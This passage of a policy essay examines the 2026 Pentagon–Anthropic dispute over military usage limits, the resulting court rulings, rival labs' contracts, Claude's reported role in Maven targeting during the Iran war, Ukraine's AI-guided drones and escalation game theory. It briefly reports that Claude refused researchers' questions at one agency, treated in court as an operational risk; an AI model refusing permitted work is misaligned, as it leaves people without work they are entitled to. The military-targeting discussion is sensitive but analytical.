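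Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, describes a much wider refusal. In a November interview recounted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. He may have been referring to the company's general usage policy rather than the two exceptions it asked for in negotiations. But Anthropic had said that national security agencies used its models for operational planning and cyber operations, so it was not refusing all work close to combat.

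The best evidence that the option of switching suppliers affected the negotiations comes from Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). A senior official said that one of the other three companies, which a source identified as xAI, had already accepted "all lawful use" at any level of classification. Another official acknowledged that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three. Officials also conceded that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. As in the worked example, the Pentagon had found a willing rival and was deciding whether it could tolerate the disruption of switching.

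On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until the end of the week to comply, according to a Brookings Institution podcast. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to companies tied to foreign adversaries. He told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic and allowed six months for a handover. "America's warfighters will never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech," he wrote in a post quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The Pentagon formally notified the company on 5 March, according to Toropin (2026).

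OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's declaration. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed". Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight technology companies, including xAI and Google but not Anthropic, to use their models and services on classified systems.

### The courts reach two answers

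Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The statute in her case, part of the law governing the armed forces, covers the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a system. She found that the designation did not meet the statute's requirements, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

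Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The case depended on a procurement law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person". The majority held that the law does not require hostile intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the judges attributed the Pentagon's order to Anthropic refusing a contract term, not to its public advocacy.

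The evidence of danger was fairly modest. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a breach of its terms. The majority accepted that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since fixed the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

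Under the majority's reasoning, the government could exclude many suppliers if they also insisted on limits that it considered dangerous, because every company that sells a model trains it and can usually update it. On 13 October, Anthropic made a version of this argument when it asked the full court to rehear the case, warning that companies would risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

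Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. The court had apparently not decided by early December 2026, so the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its own systems and contracts, while Lin's injunction blocked the broader designation.

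### Seven months to replace one model

The worked example treats switching as a single cost that the ministry pays at once, but the Pentagon took more than seven months, during a war, to stop using Claude.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's declaration, and American forces were using Claude. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's digital and AI office, expected to need over a month just to begin the transition away from Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 10 September Michael said that the transition was about 90% complete and that all the work on Maven, the intelligence platform that Palantir operates for the Pentagon, had moved months earlier, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

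Other people with knowledge of the work disagree. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that the Pentagon told the BBC on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. Michael had an interest in making the move sound easy, and former officials and contractors may not have known about every system. Either way, the Pentagon missed Hegseth's original late-August deadline.

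Michael's November interview leaves some doubt about whether the break is complete. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not doing so for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do, which does not rule out other uses. He had earlier treated Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, as a separate matter that concerned the whole government.

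The delay shows that a deeply embedded supplier can hold its position for a while. Lauren Kahn, a CSET analyst and former defence official, told the BBC that such systems are "not just plug and play", and the Pentagon kept buying for months from a company that it had declared a danger. But the Pentagon also learned to avoid such dependence. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, and the Pentagon now wants several. The next company that refuses a demand will probably be much easier to replace.

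### What the new contracts permit

OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its system for "all lawful purposes", the phrase that Anthropic had rejected. The contract language quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* permits such use consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols.

Yet OpenAI (2026) also announced limits. Its March statement ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The list covers both subjects of Anthropic's limits and adds a third. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, and said that it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

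The strength of the limits depends largely on who decides what they mean. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would apply even to legal uses, while OpenAI's contract relies heavily on existing law. In published answers quoted by the blogger drew337494 in *Perfectly Transparent*, OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the government could not loosen the limits by changing its policies. This wording does not restrict uses that are already legal, but it gives useful protection against future changes if a court or an official accepts OpenAI's reading.

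OpenAI has also worded its limit on weapons in more than one way. Its statement excludes using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Altman's announcement, quoted by The Intercept (2026), described a principle of "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems". A commander can be responsible for a weapon that chooses its own targets, so Altman's version might allow uses that the statement forbids.

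If they work, OpenAI's technical controls could prove more useful than a written ban that nobody can check. The company runs the model from the cloud, with its own safety software, and says that it can check whether the Pentagon respects the limits. It does not install the model on "edge devices" such as the computer inside a drone. But a model in a data centre can choose targets for a weapon that has a data link, so keeping it off the drone does not by itself guarantee that a human makes the decision.

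Outsiders can't tell how well the controls work. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the 27 February OpenAI amendment that The Intercept obtained. The amendment also allows OpenAI engineers to work inside military commands. They might notice misuse, but their stated job is to help the military use the system.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes contract text that calls for models with "minimal refusal rates", which suggests what the Pentagon hoped for. A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says that the text was an early draft and that it rejected the clause. It has not released the full contract, and the government redacted the corresponding passage in the later amendment. If OpenAI's account is right, the episode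 would show that a company competing for the contract could still turn down a demand.

Less is known about Google and xAI. The documents released so far contain no oversight section, but the government had not yet produced the companies' agreements for classified networks when The Intercept published, so this is weak evidence that they agreed to no oversight terms. If Axios's source was right, xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard without exceptions.

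OpenAI kept Anthropic's two limits as stated principles but changed how they operate. They now depend mostly on existing law, on controls that OpenAI runs and on the Pentagon's good faith. The Intercept concludes that the wording permits any use the government considers legal. Much of the contract is secret, so that conclusion may be too harsh, but OpenAI has not published enough to disprove it.

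### Did competition defeat a safeguard?

There is a fairly strong case that rivalry weakened limits on military use. Anthropic's terms held while its model was the only one of its kind on classified networks. Once the Pentagon had other suppliers, it chose months of disruption over accepting the two exceptions in Anthropic's terms. Rivals took over the work, at least one of them apparently without exceptions.

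But competition was only part of the pressure on Anthropic. Losing a contract worth at most $200 million would have been a minor setback. The designation was the serious threat, because it could scare away every business that also sells to the Pentagon. That threat came from the power of the state, though rivals made it easier to carry out. A government facing a true monopolist might have tried legal compulsion or an open-weight model instead.

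Refusal also cost less than the worked example implies. Anthropic claims it lost billions of dollars in business, though no court has confirmed that estimate. Yet it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Harris and Cho also report a surge in public use of Claude after the government acted. A company with a large civilian market can afford to refuse, but one that depends mainly on defence contracts probably can't.

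It is less clear what the lost safeguard would have prevented. The public record does not show that the Pentagon has used a rival's model for either of the purposes Anthropic ruled out. Autonomous weapons can also work without a language model. The Intercept mentions a New York Times report from August on fully autonomous drones guided by machine-learning software, but does not connect that software to any of the four companies.

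### Who should set the limits?

The opposing view is that it was not Anthropic's place to impose the safeguard. Voters can remove a government that misuses force, but they have no say over a company's terms of service. A military also needs to know that its tools will work during an operation, and it can't plan around a supplier's changing judgement. Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, who opposes much of what the Pentagon is doing in her work on personal data and targeting, told The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to make decisions in warfare that are properly obligations of the state.

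Michael's practical argument for several suppliers is also sound. The leading model changes every few weeks, and a force tied to one company may end up with an inferior tool. But this argument holds even if every supplier sets limits on military use. The Pentagon could have bought from four companies that all ruled out fully autonomous weapons. By excluding Anthropic, it gave up one of the few frontier developers, which makes it harder to avoid depending on any one company.

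The democratic argument is most convincing where a legislature has decided the matter. Under "all lawful purposes", the executive branch, which is also the customer, decides on every use that Congress has not addressed. A statute would apply to every American supplier, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by changing companies. In the worked example, a statute would have the same effect as all three developers holding firm, but none of them would have to trust the others.

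Congress has begun to consider such rules. A Senate panel approved some in the summer (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), and the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* argues for including them in the 2027 defence bill. Democrats won both chambers in November, and their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is still unclear what form the new majority's work on AI will take, and that some committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel that would reduce their authority.

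## When does access to a model become military strength?

An armed force that has obtained a capable model on acceptable terms still has to use it to fight better. Political scientists have studied this step for decades, using aircraft carriers, railways and electricity as examples. They largely agree that having an invention isn't enough, but disagree about what else a military needs.

### Theories of who gains

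The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power* summarises the argument of Michael Horowitz's book, known as adoption-capacity theory. It holds that whether a military takes up a new way of fighting depends on whether it has the money to buy or build the technology and can change how it recruits, trains and operates. An expensive innovation that fits existing routines favours rich, established powers, while a cheap one that upsets those routines can favour newcomers, which have less to protect.

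*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) gives the aircraft carrier as an example. The Royal Navy invented it but was so committed to battleships that it mainly wanted aircraft to spot targets for their guns. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to battleships and saw that carriers could strike by themselves. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed, because coordinating the ship, its aircraft and the rest of the fleet is very difficult.

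If the software is nearly free, the financial barrier to adoption that Horowitz describes mostly disappears, but the organisational one remains. Language models should then spread quickly where they help people do their existing jobs, but slowly where they threaten someone's status or require a new kind of unit. Horowitz similarly predicted in 2018 that Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage with AI, would be fairly easy to adopt because it didn't disrupt any high-status military job. He contrasted it with the X-47B, a drone that could fly from aircraft carriers by itself, which the US military declined to fund. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* he also argued that AI's many uses, and the many companies and countries developing it, will limit the advantage of being first.

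Jeffrey Ding is more optimistic about large technological economies. He argues that a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology widely through its economy than from inventing it, and that spreading it takes a broad base of ordinary engineers. *Engines of Power*, which Ding wrote with Allan Dafoe, applies this to armed forces. It argues that militaries connected to a strong industrial base in the technology benefit most, because the technology affects many military innovations, takes a long time to spread and helps partly through indirect gains in productivity. On this account, free models could widen the gap between countries, because any country can download them but only some have thousands of people who know how to use them.

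In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued that modern weapons have become so complex that an imitator needs much more than the plans. Much of the knowledge is in the experience of engineers and organisations, so spies can't easily steal it. Imperial Germany matched Britain's Dreadnought battleship within a few years, whereas China struggled to match the American F-22 fighter despite extensive espionage. The Gillis' argument concerns hardware, but it fairly clearly implies that a free AI model lowers the price of one component without making it easier to get hundreds of components to work together. Simple devices with AI in them should therefore spread widely, but not large integrated systems.

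The theories differ most on whether a small, flexible force with little industry behind it can turn access to a model into military strength. Horowitz gives it a real chance, Ding gives it much less, and the Gillis think it depends on how complicated a system the force is trying to build. All three theories imply that counting downloads is a poor way to measure military power. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, reached a similar view from practical experience. He told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that the most important thing is working out how to use a technology, rather than having it first or even having the best version.

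### What a download leaves out

A language model can summarise a report about an enemy column only after a person or sensor has spotted the column. In 2024 the Maven system at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Smaller forces can buy some of this capability. Ukraine used Palantir's software to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence when it liberated Kherson, as the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* recounts.

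Even the United States is short of usable data and computing power. According to Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, the manager of an Army AI programme said in 2024 that the service's data was scattered and unlabelled, and the Navy was keeping only a tiny share of the data its warships produced. In October 2026 officials were still trying to make the Pentagon's data reliable enough for AI to use (MeriTalk, *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI*, 2026). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, called computing power one of the department's biggest challenges, because it can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the department has asked Congress to fund its own data centres, along with portable ones for troops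 in the field.

The table roughly compares typical cases. A middle power at war or an armed group with a generous state sponsor may do much better.

| What the model does not supply | Major power | Middle power | Armed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites, aircraft, radar and intercepts of its own | Some of its own, plus commercial images and allies' intelligence | Small drones, phones and commercial images |
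| Secure networks | Extensive, but slow to accept new software | Smaller, and often tied to an ally's | Commercial apps and improvised links |
| Labelled military data | Huge archives, mostly unlabelled | Little, unless it is fighting or allies share | Its own footage, and few people to label it |
| Computing hardware at the front | Affordable, though secure capacity is short | Commercial chips in modest numbers | Laptops and small boards |
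| Trained staff | Thousands, plus contractors | Few, and civilian firms compete for them | A handful, whom it can easily lose |
| Tested procedures | Detailed, but slow to change | Partly borrowed from allies | Quick to change, with few checks |

A force can buy sensors and chips fairly quickly, but it needs years to build up data, staff and procedures, and usually does so by running operations. A middle power can skip some of this work by buying a finished system such as Maven, which NATO allies already use. But a force that buys Maven depends on Palantir and the US government, so buying it spreads military AI in a different way from downloading a free model.

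### What Claude added to Maven

The best-documented use of a commercial generative model in war is Anthropic's Claude inside the Maven Smart System, the platform Palantir built out of Project Maven. The system puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on one map. Narrow image-recognition software marks possible targets. The system then ranks the aircraft or missiles available to strike them, and users can order the strike and watch the result.

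Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. According to CSIS, language models appear to let analysts question Maven in ordinary language. The models also appear able to look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision software.

Press reports differ on how large a role Claude played in the Iran war. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a Washington Post account in which Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that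 Claude was closer to a sophisticated interface. The parts of Maven that fuse data and assess damage are older than any large language model, and Claude didn't directly recommend targets.

Defense One's version better fits what is known about Maven's design. But even if another program first detected the targets, a model that summarises the evidence and coordinates the other software can still affect which ones an officer notices.

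Even less is known about the use of AI in Venezuela. The American military reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University. CSIS says the model ran through an unspecified Palantir system, and Steckler writes that how it was used remains unclear. The raid's success doesn't show that Claude helped, since American special forces carried out difficult raids long before they had language models.

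### Was targeting faster?

American officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb over 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the Iran campaign (Terrill, 2026, in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Stanley, the Pentagon's digital and AI chief, put the total at 13,000 in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, within the CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, reported by Al-Monitor (2026).

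These are counts of strikes, and they don't show how many the military could have carried out without Maven, let alone without Claude. The only public estimate of the language model's contribution comes from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which helped run Maven. In Steckler's account, computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and Claude raised it to 5,000. CSIS cites a matching claim, of a tenfold gain followed by a fivefold one, which Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* attributes to an anonymous official at the same agency. Both accounts probably come from the same person, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

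The United States struck about 340 targets a day. If the official was right, computer vision alone would have given it enough targeting capacity for an average day of the war. The number of strikes was presumably limited by something else, such as aircraft, munitions or the number of targets worth hitting. Claude may still have saved staff time or helped planners consider and reject more possible targets, but nobody has published figures for either.

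CSIS also quotes an assessment of exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024. With Maven, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is impressive, although an exercise is easier than a war. It's also mostly or entirely evidence about the older kinds of AI, because Palantir didn't announce that Claude was available on classified networks until November 2024.

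A model can save no more time in an operation than its part of the work used to take. If a part that takes a fraction *f* of the total time becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*) times faster. Suppose a strike takes ten hours to prepare and AI cuts a four-hour step to five minutes. That step is now 48 times faster, but the strike still takes just over six hours to prepare, which is about 1.6 times faster overall. Commanders who want more than that have to shorten the other steps, including the checks.

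Speed is also a poor measure of strength. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, accepts that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American strikes, but argues that it brought neither strategic success nor a change in how America fights. He compares counting targets to counting the bombs dropped on Vietnam.

### Accuracy and the school at Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other accounts put the deaths above 170.

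The error began with outdated intelligence. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard site. Satellite images showed new walls by 2017 and a painted playground in 2018. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the database. Staff then entered the site into Maven with its old label.

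The claims about AI come from anonymous officials who worked on the Pentagon's unreleased investigation. They told the newspaper that Maven had cut hours of work on target lists to several minutes, and that some people at Central Command relied on it too much, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the work.

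Other causes were at least as important. Hegseth had cut the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. None of these staff reviewed the site. There is no public evidence that Claude chose the school. But the case is good evidence about procedures, the last row of the table above, because the richest military in the world had the model, the sensors and an analyst who had spotted the problem, and its staff still misunderstood what the software checked.

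No published error rate shows whether AI-assisted targeting kills more or fewer civilians than older methods. The Belfer Center suggests that AI could reduce mistaken identification, which is plausible, since software can compare more images than a tired analyst can. CSIS says that Maven can also speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but after Minab that is hard to accept without data. The number of mistakes also depends on the pace of strikes. If one target in 200 is a mistake, a campaign that strikes 50 targets a day makes one mistake every four days, while a campaign that strikes 340 makes nearly two a day. At the faster pace, AI would have to cut the error rate by about 85% to keep the daily number of mistakes the same.

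### Gaza

Israel's targeting systems Gospel and Lavender are not foundation models, so the evidence about commercial generative models in Gaza concerns cloud services that Israel bought from American companies.

Citing internal company data, the Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. Israeli officers told the agency that the military used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, and that analysts could check the results against Israel's own targeting systems. In May 2025 Microsoft confirmed that it supplied the defence ministry with cloud and AI services, including translation. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had used them to target or harm people in Gaza, but that it couldn't see what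 customers do on their own servers. In September it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

Israel's purchase and heavy use of these services is well established. The evidence that they contributed to particular strikes comes from interviews, and nobody has published measurements of how they affected the speed or accuracy of targeting, or the number of civilians killed. Translation is probably the most valuable service, because an army that records millions of calls can't hire enough Arabic speakers to listen to them. But a translation error can make an innocent conversation look suspicious, and we can't tell how often that happened from the 200-fold rise in use.

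### AI guidance in Ukraine's attack drones

The most striking reported gains from military AI come from much cheaper equipment. Both sides in Ukraine steer small attack drones over a video link, which jamming often cuts before the drone arrives. With a guidance module, the pilot can select a target and the drone flies the rest of the way on its own. Steckler cites a March 2025 CSIS finding that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells such a module for $300.

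The arithmetic explains why armies want them. Assume that a drone costs $500 without the module, and take the middle of each range:

- Without guidance, 15% arrive, so each arrival costs 500 / 0.15, or about $3,300.
- With guidance, the drone costs $800 and 75% arrive, so each arrival costs about $1,070.

On these assumptions, the module pays for itself if it raises the arrival rate to just 24%, so the purchase would make sense even if the reported gain were badly exaggerated. The gain may well be exaggerated, since a unit might give its best equipment to its best pilots, and the success rate changes whenever the enemy changes its jamming. Reaching a target also doesn't guarantee destroying it, and Steckler notes that the precision of these strikes remains low.

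The AI used in drones is mostly image recognition and navigation, with very little generative AI. Systems that combine images with language-based reasoning are still mostly limited to simulations and demonstrations. The best object-detection models that fit on a small device perform about 30% worse than the laboratory versions, and reasoning models are far too slow for a drone in flight. Every drone still needs at least one pilot, and some units prefer to avoid jamming by controlling drones through a fibre-optic cable, which needs no AI.

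The drones are nonetheless useful evidence for the theories. A $300 module on a simple airframe spread quickly, as the Gillis would expect. Ukraine had a desperate need and could protect few of its old routines, which fits Horowitz's theory. Commercial products also crossed borders despite government controls. Russia, for example, obtains Nvidia's small Jetson processors through grey-market suppliers. Little of this depended on competition in generative AI.

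### Armed groups

The Belfer Center warns that open-source models let terrorists and militias do more damage, but it gives no case of a group that has used one to fight better. The evidence that extremists use AI for propaganda is stronger. In 2023 the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism said it had archived over 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from extremist channels. Using AI this way makes propaganda easier to produce but doesn't give a group a battlefield capability.

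Scharre thinks that cheap autonomous weapons favour smaller groups, at least relatively. He cites Ukraine's naval drones, which cost a few tens of millions of dollars in total and sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. But Ukraine is a state with engineers, factories and foreign intelligence. A militia can buy small drones and probably guidance modules. Those are a more immediate concern than a militia's language model, which would have few sensors and little secret information to work with.

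### Could AI agents do the adopting?

All the barriers above depend on people having to clean the data, connect the systems and write the software. AI agents now write code and operate other programs for hours at a time. If they can do this integration, a free model might supply part of the adoption capacity a military needs to use it, and theories based on aircraft carriers and fighter jets would underestimate how quickly AI can spread.

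Some American evidence from 2026 supports this. When the Iran war began, the US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, put data specialists on its operations floor. Its chief data and AI officer, Ryan Samuelson, said they built about 33 applications in two weeks (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). Each team had 24 hours to produce a first working version. One tool summarised the previous day's flights and cargo in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four or five people several hours. About half of the applications are still in use. The Vanguard USA found no independent confirmation of the figures (*Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, 2026).

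Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads a Pentagon task force on generative AI, gives a similar example from the Army. He says an agent his team built in a tent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15 (MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*). Adoption has also sped up across the department, with Maven growing from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000 by September.

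But the Transportation Command built its tools inside Maven, which the Pentagon and its contractors had been developing for nine years. The data were already flowing and the network was secure. Samuelson also gives much of the credit to seating the specialists beside the people who had the problems, which is the kind of organisational change Horowitz describes. It isn't clear how much of the code AI wrote. CSIS notes that neither the government nor its contractors has said publicly whether AI agents write Maven's own software.

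Coding may not be the main bottleneck either. The Pentagon needed more than seven months to replace Claude, even though it could buy some of the best coding tools in the world. Michael blamed the delay on integrating models into protected classified systems. Agents can write a connector between two databases overnight, but people still have to grant security clearances and persuade rival services to share their data.

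These examples all come from the country with the most infrastructure, so they're weak evidence about anyone else. A better test would be whether a military without anything like Maven could use agents and commercial data to build a working equivalent in months. Middle powers seem most likely to succeed, because many already have sensors, networks and disciplined staffs, and mainly lack software engineers. An armed group with the same agents could write better software, but it would have few sensors or networks for the software to connect.

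## Would wider spread make war or escalation more likely?

States respond to what they think a rival can do, so military AI can make them feel less secure even while armies are struggling to adopt it. Wider spread could raise the risk of war in three ways. Governments may arm faster because they fear falling behind. In a crisis, each side may have more to gain from attacking first. Leaders may also get into a war nobody wanted because software failed or they misread a rival's move.

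Any of these can get worse while the others don't. The United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, but once both had missiles on submarines that would survive an attack, neither could expect to gain much by striking first. Accidents were still possible. In 1983, sunlight reflected off clouds caused a Soviet warning system to report American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

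### The security dilemma

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the standard account of the security dilemma in his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. States have to arm themselves because no world government protects them, and each one's precautions can alarm the others.

Jervis argued that the severity of the problem depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Together, these two variables give four cases.

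| | Offensive and defensive arms look alike | States can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack is easier** | The most dangerous case. Any purchase may be a threat, and waiting is risky. | Peaceful states can show their intentions, but still have to guard against sudden attack. |
| **Defence is easier** | Purchases cause alarm, but a state can protect itself without matching every one. | The safest case. States can buy defences that threaten nobody. |

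This scheme is hard to apply to software. Hickey points out that before a government can ask whether a rival's system is offensive or defensive, it has to know whether the system is military at all. A data centre could be training a weather model or a tool for planning air strikes. Hickey rates how easily outsiders can tell the difference at each stage of development. Algorithms are the hardest to judge, and data is only slightly easier. Computing power is somewhat easier, because chip-making machines and data centres leave physical traces. Military hardware is the easiest. Fine-tuning adds to the problem because it is quick, which leaves a state's neighbours little time to notice.

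Hickey's example of the opposite situation is Aegis, an American missile-defence system that runs on narrow software. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in the Black Sea because it would not be very effective against Russian missiles. The United States could therefore guard against Iran without alarming Russia. If the software could also learn to track longer-range missiles, Russia would have less reason to feel safe.

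But Hickey also concedes that Aegis would need different hardware to do more, and Russia could see that hardware. Downloading a language model does not give a state more missile launchers, and its neighbours can still count the ones it has. The ambiguity is worst in work that needs no distinctive equipment, such as intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. An intruder in a network may be trying to detect a planned attack or preparing its own. AI could also reduce the ambiguity by helping analysts search satellite images and other data for signs of military activity. Hickey leaves open which effect will be larger.

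Nobody yet knows whether AI makes attack easier in general. The effect probably differs between computer networks, drones and nuclear forces, and scholars have long complained that the offence-defence balance is vague and hard to measure. But leaders' beliefs about the balance affect crisis stability more than the balance itself does.

### When does it pay to adopt fast AI?

Petrov had a few minutes to doubt his computer's warning. Suppose, for illustration, that two hostile states are each deciding whether to adopt AI decision aids that shorten the time between a warning and a response. If neither adopts them, each gets a payoff of 10. If both do, neither gains an advantage and their staffs have less time to catch errors, so each gets 4. If only one does, the other gets 0 and the adopter gets *A*, which includes whatever it gains from being able to move first in a crisis.

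| | Rival stays slow | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay slow** | 10 | 0 |
| **Go fast** | *A* | 4 |

If *A* is 13, each state does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. It gets 13 instead of 10 if the rival doesn't go fast, and 4 instead of 0 if the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states go fast and get 4, although both would get 10 if neither did.

If *A* is 7, a state does better by staying slow when its rival is slow (10 versus 7) and by going fast when its rival is fast (4 versus 0). This is a coordination problem. Both states can stay slow without either regretting it, but each has to trust the other to do the same.

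How much trust they need depends on *A*. Let *p* be the probability that the rival stays slow. The expected payoff is 10*p* from staying slow and *Ap* + 4(1 − *p*) from going fast, so staying slow is better only if *p* is above 4 / (14 − *A*). If *A* is 7, a state has to be more than about 57% sure that its rival will stay slow. If *A* is 9, it has to be more than 80% sure, even though both states would still prefer that both stayed slow.

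Wider spread makes that trust harder to maintain. Suppose a state is 95% sure that each rival, taken separately, will stay slow, and gets 0 if it stays slow while any of them goes fast. With one rival, its confidence is above the 80% it needs to stay slow. With five, the chance that all of them stay slow is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the state goes fast even though none of its rivals has become more aggressive.

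Even in the prisoner's dilemma, both states may stay slow if each is likely enough to notice the other going fast. Suppose each stays slow unless it sees the other change, and let *q* be the chance that it notices in time to catch up before a crisis. A state that secretly goes fast gets 4 if its rival notices in time and 13 if not, or 13 − 9*q* on average. This is less than the 10 it gets when both stay slow, provided *q* is above one third. Imperfect inspection can therefore be enough, but *q* may be close to zero if a military update looks like any other software update.

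Poor visibility also causes false alarms. A government that mistakes a rival's logistics software for a strike-planning tool may rush its own military AI without good reason, and the rival will see this real change and rush too. Inspectors could reduce both kinds of error, but they would have to examine systems that hold a state's military and commercial secrets.

The payoffs are invented, and nobody has measured *A* for any real pair of states. *A* may be modest where AI speeds up only one step of a long process, but it would be large if a few minutes' lead let one side destroy the other's missiles on the ground.

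### Language models in simulated crises

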